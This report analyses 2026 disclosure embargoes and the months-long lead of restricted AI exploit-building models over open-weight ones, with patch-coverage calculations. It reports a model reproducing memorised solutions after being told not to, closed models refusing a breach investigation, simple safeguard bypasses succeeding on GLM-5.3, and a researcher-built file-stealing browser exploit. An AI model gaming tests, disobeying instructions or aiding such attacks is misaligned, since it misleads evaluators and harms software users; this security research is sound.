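A volunteer maintainer loses no sales when attackers exploit a flaw. In the model's terms, λ is close to zero, so a deadline puts little financial pressure on the maintainer. Most maintainers care about their users anyway, but they have limited free time to work on fixes.

The growing number of reports makes this worse. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites a count of more than 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Suppose a project can fix ten flaws a month and receives reports of twenty. After six months, sixty are waiting, and a new report handled in order would wait six months. The project would miss the deadline whether it was 30, 60 or 90 days, and could catch up only by receiving fewer reports, fixing flaws faster or ignoring some reports.

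Anthropic says it will include guidance with each report, provide a patch or temporary defence where possible, and agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. These steps address the right problem, because they make it easier for projects to fix flaws quickly instead of only increasing the consequences of delay. They may not help enough, since even with a ready-made patch, somebody still has to check that it works and doesn't break anything.

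Bressers would rather give up the secrecy. He points out that during an embargo, maintainers can't use their public code repository, their usual automatic tests or reviewers from the community. They also have to keep track of who knows about which bug, and he thinks most leaks happen because somebody forgets a step. Even large companies with teams that do only this make mistakes. He tells volunteers that they owe nobody an embargo, since open-source licences provide software "as is".

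GNOME, a free desktop for Linux, had a simpler version of the problem. The person who manages its security reports wrote in GNOME (2026) that the maintainers of its individual projects could not see confidential reports in the central tracker, so the embargo hid flaws from the people who were supposed to fix them. The manager had planned to publish some reports immediately, then suggested giving all GNOME developers access to the tracker.

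Some people in open source dispute that secrecy has lost its value. On the oss-security mailing list, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates reports for several large projects, relayed the objection that AI services are slow and expensive. Saying that someone else could find a flaw with the same model is then like saying that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley still decided to tell colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary. The objection was fair in spring 2026, but it gets weaker as models get cheaper.

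Bressers admits that his case for public reports is speculation, and that a critical flaw left in a public tracker for months might help attackers. His argument is persuasive for minor flaws, where an attack does little harm and the hours spent on an embargo could go into fixing something worse. For a critical flaw in widely used software, a few days of private work can still protect many people, as it did for React.

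### Red Hat's case for trust

The best-known defence of a more deliberate process came from Red Hat, whose business depends on preparing tested fixes for its customers. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that however fast AI finds flaws and writes exploits, people still have to run the response and trust one another. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the company's case in more detail. After a flaw is found, specialists still have to confirm it, judge its real effect, develop a reliable fix and tell operators how to protect themselves. That takes coordination and trust among researchers, maintainers, engineers and users, and the speed of machines cannot replace that trust.

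Rushed patches cause harm. Hendrix and Faler report outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies within about a week in November 2026. Hurried patching is a plausible but unproven cause. Longer embargoes would not necessarily help, since in the 2008 model extra time does not always produce a better patch. Much of the haste may also come from the number of patches companies have to install, which a longer embargo on each flaw would not reduce.

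The argument about coordination is stronger, because the model has only one vendor, while real flaws may involve dozens. But more coordination doesn't have to take more time. The Linux maintainers' trouble with Spectre came largely from late notice and from Intel keeping engineers apart. If the companies had trusted one another more, they could have finished sooner. Trust also makes leaks less likely, though it doesn't reduce the chance of rediscovery.

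Red Hat prefers embargoes of less than 30 days, which is shorter than its argument may suggest, though it tries to keep the dates realistic. This limit is no longer than Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws. Red Hat differs from Project Zero mainly in wanting the participants to agree on the date, rather than fixing it in advance. An agreed date can allow for a difficult repair, but it also lets the slowest vendor delay everyone else.

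Red Hat also has a commercial interest. Its parent, IBM (2026), announced in October that their Lightwell service had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, and that business customers could submit the components they use for priority repair. Red Hat therefore benefits from a system in which experienced intermediaries receive flaws early and customers pay for their judgement, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

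Red Hat's embargo guidance calls trust "the currency of an embargo" and says the company publishes immediately once a secret is out. Space Rogue (2026), who works at the security company Semgrep, described a case from November in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*. Semgrep got less than a day's notice of a serious flaw and prepared protections for its customers. Other companies then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue wrote that people remember who can't be trusted. The companies that published early may be left out of the next embargo, but that risk didn't stop them.

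## How was the lead of closed AI models used for defence in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find software vulnerabilities and build working exploits for them by itself. Anthropic would not sell the model to the public but gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, hoping they would fix their software before attackers had anything similar. By about the end of August, less than five months later, anyone could download a Chinese model that built exploits nearly as often in Anthropic's tests.

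Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because of the exploits it could develop. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn a vulnerability into the building blocks of an attack, such as a way to change a program's memory, and then combine these into a complete attack. This ability worried Anthropic's researchers more than the model's skill at finding flaws. Anthropic also held the model back because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, according to its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026).

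In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase over the following months. Project Glasswing could do little to prevent these attacks, because finding new flaws doesn't get existing patches installed.

### Who could use the restricted models

About 50 organisations took part in the first weeks, including Cisco, Cloudflare and at least one bank. Anthropic chose partners whose software supports the internet and other essential services, because fixing that software also protects everyone who relies on it. This favoured large organisations, as the Spectre embargo had. It left out most small companies and nearly all the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Many volunteers received bug reports produced by the model, but few could run the model on their own code.

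Organisations outside the programme could get weaker tools. Anthropic released Claude Security, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to scan business customers' code and propose fixes. Anthropic also let approved security professionals use its models without some of the usual safeguards. On request, it gave qualifying customers the instructions and software that it and its partners had used to scan code.

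OpenAI also restricted its strongest hacking tools. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that by late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. An organisation approved only by Anthropic therefore no longer had access to the best model for every task.

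Anthropic's partners had hardly any time as the only people with a model of this kind. In April, AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from two closed models, the second of which was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI could still monitor and block its users, so the defensive window remained open, but keeping attackers away from such abilities depended on two companies' safeguards from the first month.

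The safeguards sometimes stopped defenders too. The leading American models refused to help when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, was investigating a security breach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI. Investigators often need to ask the same questions as attackers, and an organisation in an emergency may not have time to apply for approval.

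### What the partners found

After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

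Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners had fixed. It withheld the details until enough users had the patches, which is reasonable, but it means the best-known result of Project Glasswing is the number of vulnerabilities found.

According to the update, patched software was also reaching users much more quickly. As evidence, it cited a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches, Microsoft's expectation that its releases would keep growing, and Oracle finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These examples all concern vendors writing patches. Nobody had measured how many customers installed them, and a customer who gets five times as many patches may well take longer to install each one.

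### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects and gave much fuller figures for these. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the high or critical ones by trying to reproduce each flaw and reassessing its severity. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating.

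If the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, the 6,202 reports contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That estimate is too high if the firms checked the most convincing reports first rather than choosing more or less at random.

Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and that they had patched 75. Most of the 6,202 flaws had never reached a maintainer, and the groups are not neatly nested, so 75 of 6,202, or 1.2%, is not the maintainers' fix rate.

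| Number | What it counts | Who judged the severity |
|---|---|---|
| 6,202 | Suspected serious flaws | Mythos Preview |
| 1,752 | Those that people had checked | Mythos Preview, before the check |
| 1,587 | Those that proved to be real | Mythos Preview, before the check |
| 1,094 | Those confirmed as serious | Security firms, or occasionally Anthropic |
| 530 | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | Maintainers or security firms where possible, otherwise Claude |
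| 75 | Reported serious flaws with a patch | The same mixture |

Some maintainers had asked to receive reports immediately, without a human check. Anthropic sent them 1,129 of these, and the model had rated 175 of them high or critical. The 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported therefore include some that were never among the 1,094 it had confirmed. Without the 175, it had reported 355 serious flaws, and it had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. These add up to 1,182, which is 88 more than the 1,094 confirmed. The checkers may have raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower, but the update doesn't explain the difference.

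The best measure of how maintainers were coping is 75 out of 530, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons why this was so low:

- Many of the reports were recent, and its policy at the time gave maintainers 90 days.
- Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself and had probably missed some.
- Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

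The first reason was sound in May but weaker by November, when some serious reports had passed that deadline. The second is hard to judge because a count will miss unannounced patches. The third has the best support: several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious bug. This average presumably covers only bugs already patched, and the easiest repairs tend to come first, so the average for all serious bugs was probably much longer.

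If maintainers wrote all 75 patches in the 45 days after 7 April and kept up that pace, they would have written about 240 of an expected 3,900 by 28 August. The pace probably rose as deadlines approached, but it would have had to rise many times over to clear the backlog before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic set up a public dashboard to track the open-source work. Four months later, however, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's study of the model that ended its lead, still described Glasswing's achievement using May's figure of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities found.

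### Why Mozilla did better

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not break the 271 down by severity, so they can't be compared directly with the 75 serious flaws patched in open-source projects. Still, Mozilla had made more fixes in one product than the maintainers of 1,000 projects had made for the serious flaws in Anthropic's reports.

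Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code. They could run the model, confirm a flaw, write the patch and put it into the next release without waiting for an outside report. A volunteer who gets a report has to understand it first, and may also have a day job.

In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, mostly in code they owned. Anyone could buy access to Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic said these patches came faster than open-source ones largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs had to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. So in the first weeks, having someone ready to fix the code probably mattered more than having the strongest model.

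### How far behind were open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the open-weight lag by finding the older closed model that a new open-weight model matches, then counting the months between their releases. AISI used two kinds of test for its July estimate of four to seven months.

The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technical person without security training could do to ones that need an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

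The second kind of test simulated an attack on a whole network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gave this result less weight because it had only a few such simulations. The simulations also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and when a model got stuck, AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had trouble keeping a long task going.

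AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. They were also cheaper to run. One long run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with a fixed budget could partly make up for a model's weaker performance by running it more times.

Other estimates are similar. A Lyptus Research study using 291 tasks found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study measured models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human, and this length had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open-weight model could therefore manage tasks about half as long as the best closed model could at the same date.

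The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. CAISI's parent agency estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, found a larger gap for GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | When published | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
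|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The difference between the last two rows matters because it affects whether GLM-5.3, which came out in August, had roughly reached the level that Anthropic had withheld from the public. If GLM-5.3 was four months behind, it had, because Mythos Preview appeared in April. If it was six or seven months behind, it had only reached the level of January or February, when Opus 4.6 was new.

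AISI's estimate of an average lag of four to seven months compared open-weight models with closed ones from before April. AISI had warned that this estimate did not predict how soon an open-weight model would match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Even the average may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compares scores on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use other companies' copies of an open-weight model to keep the test secret. Those copies may perform worse than the original, which would exaggerate the gap.

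### When did the window close?

Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, describe Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Ordinary companies could then buy access to a model of the same class, but with the safeguards.

Attackers could buy access too, so the value of the remaining lead depended on the safeguards. Fasano and colleagues later tried some simple ways around these safeguards, and none worked on the Claude models they tested. This is moderately reassuring, although Anthropic was testing its own products and a determined attacker would not stop at simple methods. The June release probably helped defenders more than attackers, because most defensive work, such as reviewing your own code, doesn't need a complete exploit.

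A week later, on 16 June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) likened its ability to work independently to that of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at about half the cost. But in hacking tests, AISI and CAISI placed it level with models from February or earlier, so its release did not give everyone the hacking ability that Glasswing's partners had. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, then did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, scoring 32% in CAISI's test. ExploitBench gives a model a computer running software with a known flaw and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit.

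GLM-5.3 came much closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August but delayed the weights by two weeks, making them due around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled settings while Z.ai tested and strengthened its protections. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that, to the knowledge of a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

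Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. But the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

The licence lets anyone use and modify GLM-5.3. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* explains how to run it on one's own machines. Its 320 billion parameters would take up about 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. That is far too much for a home computer, but a criminal group could rent a large enough server.

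Two weeks is also very little time for defence. It is the average time that Anthropic gave for patching a serious bug. A partner that found one on the first day might therefore have had a patch only as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it beforehand. Z.ai said that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical, and it offered to scan open-source projects. Axios quotes its argument that an open world "must also have an open shield". The offer was useful, but by then maintainers had enough ways to find flaws and too little time to fix them.

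Anthropic's 90-day deadline was too long for many of the flaws it had not yet reported. On 22 May the company still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report, and it was trying not to overwhelm maintainers. Any flaw reported after 30 May would not reach the deadline until after 28 August. Many of the 827 were therefore probably still secret and unpatched when a strong exploit-building model became available for download.

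### GLM-5.3 against the closed models

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in Anthropic's own test, the model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, luck alone could easily produce a difference of ten successes between two equally good models, so a difference of six doesn't show that Mythos Preview was better.

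An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 73% of the time, compared with 77% for Mythos Preview. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that misunderstands a flaw once may do so again.

Fasano and colleagues were more concerned about the safeguards. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. They concluded that the model significantly increased what attackers could do, though they accepted that it could also help defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when people see open-weight models as dangerous, but other testers also found that GLM-5.3 would help with attacks. It refused none of the range of offensive tasks that the security firm Irregular gave it, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries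 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

By August, however, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model. Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5 shows where GLM-5.3 still trailed.

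| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and confirming that they are real (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning known flaws into exploits (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 was much better at exploiting them. Four more hours widened the gap, with Mythos 5 finishing 66 more tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25 more. GLM-5.3 was also weaker at longer attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

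This was fairly good for defenders who could not get a restricted model, because they could now look for flaws in private with a tool about as good as Mythos 5. An attacker with the same tool still had more trouble turning a flaw into an attack. But Anthropic originally withheld Mythos Preview because it could build exploits, and GLM-5.3 nearly matched that earlier model on Anthropic's test.

GLM-5.3 may be weaker than some of these scores suggest. Irregular found that it repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, and reached correct answers that way. Remembering published solutions helps a model with tests built from old flaws, but less with new flaws.

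### How much of the lead was real?

Some researchers doubted from the beginning that Mythos Preview gave defenders much they didn't already have. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Axios reported that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, said its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests.

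Aisle had an obvious reason to say so, but Anthropic agreed that models on general sale could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mozilla's tenfold increase in two versions of Firefox is the best evidence on the other side. It is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model, since Mozilla may also have searched harder or learned from its earlier work with Opus 4.6.

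If the sceptics are right that public models could also find flaws, the restriction shut out fewer defenders than it seemed to. A small company could have started in April with a public model and found more bugs than it had time to fix. The restriction would then have mattered mainly because it kept the model's ability to build exploits away from attackers, which was Anthropic's main aim.

Others think restricting closed models is pointless because open-weight models soon catch up. A column in Lawfare called keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to work on security for a world in which everyone has something like Mythos 5 on their own computer. This seems right as a long-term plan, but the column undervalues a delay of a few months. Mozilla, for example, had fixed its 271 flaws within seven weeks of the April announcement.

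It is also unclear how much harm followed the end of the lead. On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models.

It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is much weaker evidence that attackers were not using the model. Someone who runs the model on a private server leaves no records with Z.ai, and investigators may never learn which model wrote an exploit. Attackers were already using similar tools. In the week of Z.ai's August announcement, before the weights came out, the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

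Irregular, Japan's institute and Epoch AI followed in October with reports on GLM-5.3 that described tests rather than attacks on real victims. Epoch AI's test came closest to a real attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how they and their colleagues used the model against the Firefox browser, which had benefited so much from Mythos Preview. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before it sends users the finished update. The team gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version came out, including fixes that users did not yet have, and asked it to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer.

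It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing. The team had spent over $100,000 altogether, mostly on building a realistic test and running preliminary experiments. A newcomer therefore could not have repeated the work for $1,000, though a criminal group could afford even the full amount.

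Published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. The attacks also used an unpublished vulnerability to get past the browser's other protections. Mozilla's work in the spring may have missed this flaw, or it may have been added to the code later. The team reported it, and Mozilla patched it on 27 October.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 on them. They did not take this as proof that Chrome was safe from open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were due in early November, and its early scores suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

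## Where does the comparison between embargoes and AI lead time hold, and where does it fail?

Project Glasswing and the Heartbleed embargo both gave a few defenders a temporary advantage, and their economics are similar. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* likens giving defenders an AI model first to the disclosure delay that Arora, Telang and Xu studied in 2008. Just as a vendor had to have a patch ready before attackers rediscovered the flaw, defenders must have protections running before attackers obtain a comparable model.

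The comparison fails on several points that affect how much a lead is worth.

| | Embargo on a flaw | Lead in AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| What defenders hold | Knowledge of one flaw | A tool that finds unknown flaws and builds exploits |
| Who sets the end date | The finder and the vendor | Mostly rival developers |
| What can end it early | A leak, a rediscovery or a revealing patch | A rival's model, stolen weights or a way around the safeguards |
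| Is there a fix at the start? | Usually not, but the vendor knows what to fix | No, and most of the flaws are still unknown |
| After a patch comes out | The secret is over | Attackers still lack the tool |
| When the work is finished | When owners have installed the patch | Never, because programmers keep writing code and models keep improving |

### An end date that nobody knows

A vendor with a 90-day deadline can plan backwards from a known date, but Glasswing's partners had no such date. In June, Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual open-weight lag at about eight months. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, found a similar average across twelve security benchmarks. Eight months from 7 April is early December, but the weights of GLM-5.3 were due around 28 August. A partner planning around the average would have had three months less than expected.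 The lag was also shrinking. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and estimated it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026.

People can disagree about when an AI lead ended, even in hindsight. GLM-5.3 roughly ended Anthropic's lead according to one test, but not according to Epoch AI's estimate. By contrast, nobody disputes that Heartbleed became public on 7 April 2014.

The lag also depends on the task. *SoK* estimates that open-weight models took about ten months to match the first capable system at finding and confirming flaws, and about a year to match the first expert one. It estimates that they are 10 to 12 months behind at writing and checking patches, though some of those figures are inferred. If this is right, people who rely on open-weight models may be able to find flaws some time before they can fix them equally well, which would favour attackers because they don't need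 to fix anything.

Governments can also interrupt a lead. R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* reports that Anthropic paused its rollout after a federal decision barred foreign nationals from using its models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's two most advanced models were withdrawn on 12 June and returned on 1 July. Some defenders may therefore have lost 19 of the window's 143 days.

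### Where a lead is better than an embargo

Publishing a patch ends an embargo, but a lead in AI capability can outlast it. The patch shows attackers where the flaw is, but if they have only weaker models, they may need longer to build an exploit, which gives system owners more time to install the patch. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at building exploits, so this extra time was probably a large part of the lead's value. The protection was incomplete, since an outsider had turned a public Linux fix into an exploit that May.

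Attackers also learn less when an AI lead ends than when an embargo ends. Disclosure gives them a known flaw in a particular program. With a newly released open-weight model, even a strong one, attackers still have to choose a program, run the model on it and find a flaw worth using. Many obscure programs may go unexamined for months.

An embargo protects people through secrecy while the vendor works on the patch, but an AI lead helps only if defenders use the new model. Landolt and colleagues compare releasing a model to defenders and attackers alike, giving it to defenders first, and withholding it from both. Withholding it leaves both sides with the previous model, so neither gains on the other.

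### Every discovery needs its own embargo

Each flaw that a partner finds with a closed model needs its own embargo, like any other flaw. Thousands of ordinary embargoes therefore run within the AI lead time, each with its own starting date.

Under the convention Anthropic described in May, a finder publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if the vendor patches it sooner. If the patch came out on day 89, the details would stay private until about day 134. A flaw on that schedule would have to be reported in the first nine days of the 143-day window for its details to be published before the weights of GLM-5.3 were due.

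These embargoes would normally end at different times, because a leak about a flaw in PHP doesn't expose one in Firefox. But when an open-weight model catches up, all the remaining undisclosed flaws become easier to discover on the same day, including those found only a week earlier. A partner that keeps finding flaws until the end of the window will always have found some too late to fix them.

### How far could patches spread in 143 days?

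An example with mostly invented numbers shows how quickly late discoveries lose their value. The window lasts 143 days, as it did from 7 April to 28 August. Confirming and reporting a flaw takes 30 days, writing the patch takes 14, and half of the remaining systems install it every 30 days. If someone finds the flaw on day *d*, patch coverage at the end of the window is

1 − 2^(−(143 − *d* − 30 − 14)/30),

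or zero if the patch isn't out by then. A flaw found on day 30 gets its patch on day 74. Owners then have 69 days to install it, which is 2.3 halvings, so about 80% of systems have the patch when the window closes.

| Day found | Day patched | Days left to install | Coverage at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 99 | 90% |
| 30 | 74 | 69 | 80% |
| 60 | 104 | 39 | 59% |
| 90 | 134 | 9 | 19% |
| 99 or later | 143 or later | 0 | 0% |

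If defenders find flaws at a steady rate throughout the window, average coverage at the end is only 42%. Nearly a third of the flaws have no patch, because defenders found them in the last 44 days.

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column is the average for flaws found at a steady rate.

| Assumption | Found on day 30 | Found on day 90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 80% | 19% | 42% |
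| Patch takes 7 days to write | 83% | 31% | 46% |
| Verification takes 15 days | 86% | 43% | 52% |
| Half of systems update every 15 days | 96% | 34% | 54% |
| Half of systems update every 45 days | 65% | 13% | 34% |
| Verification takes 90 days | 19% | 0% | 9% |

Halving installation time would help defenders slightly more than halving verification time. For flaws found late, though, faster verification helps more, because owners can't install a patch until it is released.

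Verification probably matters most in practice, because it can slow down so much. Owners install patches at roughly the same speed whether a model has found ten flaws or ten thousand, at least until the updates overwhelm them. But reports awaiting human review pile up whenever the model finds flaws faster than people can check them. By 22 May, reviewers had checked only 28% of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. An estimate of 30 days was far too short for many of the others.

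The original installation speed is optimistic too. Landolt and colleagues use an industry figure of 63 days for the mean time to fix a flaw. If systems were patched at a constant rate, half of those still unpatched would be fixed about every 44 days, close to the 45 in the table. In their own model, they make the more optimistic assumption that every system is patched after 63 days. That can't be right if 63 days is the average, since some owners must take longer.

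### What happened to the partners' own software

The best evidence on this is Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which compares public vulnerability records for 13 US organisations in Glasswing with those of Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The 13 more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per organisation each month, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Like Mozilla, these organisations seem to have kept up with verification and patching much better than open-source volunteers did.

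Mosk's data also show that some partners were already using the model in March, when their disclosures nearly doubled. Their window was longer than 143 days, so fixes for the flaws they found early had more time to reach users.

Mosk's result on attacks is harder to interpret. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because attackers were already using a smaller share of the flaws when the partners disclosed them. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses two and a half times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the exploited share falls by 60% even if nobody is safer.

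The study better supports the narrower claim that releasing more patches did not lead to more known attacks, even though each patch gave attackers another clue. This fits the idea that attackers without a similar model had trouble using the clues, but they may instead have had no interest in those flaws. Mosk could not observe when users installed the patches, so the coverage figures in the example remain untested.

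### How long should a lead last?

Landolt and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's best choice was to give defenders Mythos Preview about 168 days before everyone else, which is close to what happened. But that figure applies when there are two flaws to fix, and with one flaw the best lead is half as long. They never tried more than three flaws because the calculation grows too large, while Glasswing's partners had thousands. Their result is better evidence for giving defenders a head start than for any particular length of head start.

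*Who Does Withholding Delay?* calculates a much longer window of 1.72 years under its main assumptions. It warns against treating this as a recommendation, since the calculation allowed at most two years. It also assumes capable attackers need more than a year on average to obtain a similar model, which looks slow after GLM-5.3.

Its more useful result is a formula for the chance that a defender finishes in time. If defenders put protections in place at a rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at a rate λ, and the planned window lasts τ, the chance is

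μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)·τ)).

The main assumptions are μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95 a year. At that value of μ, protection takes nearly five months on average. With a window of 143 days, the formula gives a 54% chance of success.

Extending the window doesn't always help. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months to obtain a model some other way, such as by stealing one or using a foreign release, a one-year window gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first. A window that never closes gives them hardly any more, because most attackers will have obtained a model within the first year.

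### Policies that depend on a lead

Ee and Kraprayoon borrowed the phrase "adaptation buffer" from *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a 2025 essay by Toner, a former OpenAI board member. Toner argues that reaching any fixed level of AI ability costs less over time, so something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep that ability from terrorists permanently would have to watch more and more people, and would become less likely to succeed. Toner would rather accept that the ability will spread and prepare for it.

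Toner's buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which may be well before a model has it. Better forecasting or a modest delay in wide release could therefore lengthen the buffer. She expects it to last months or years and wants it used for large projects, such as training the operators of power and water systems and planning for recovery after a major attack. She also says it may prove too short.

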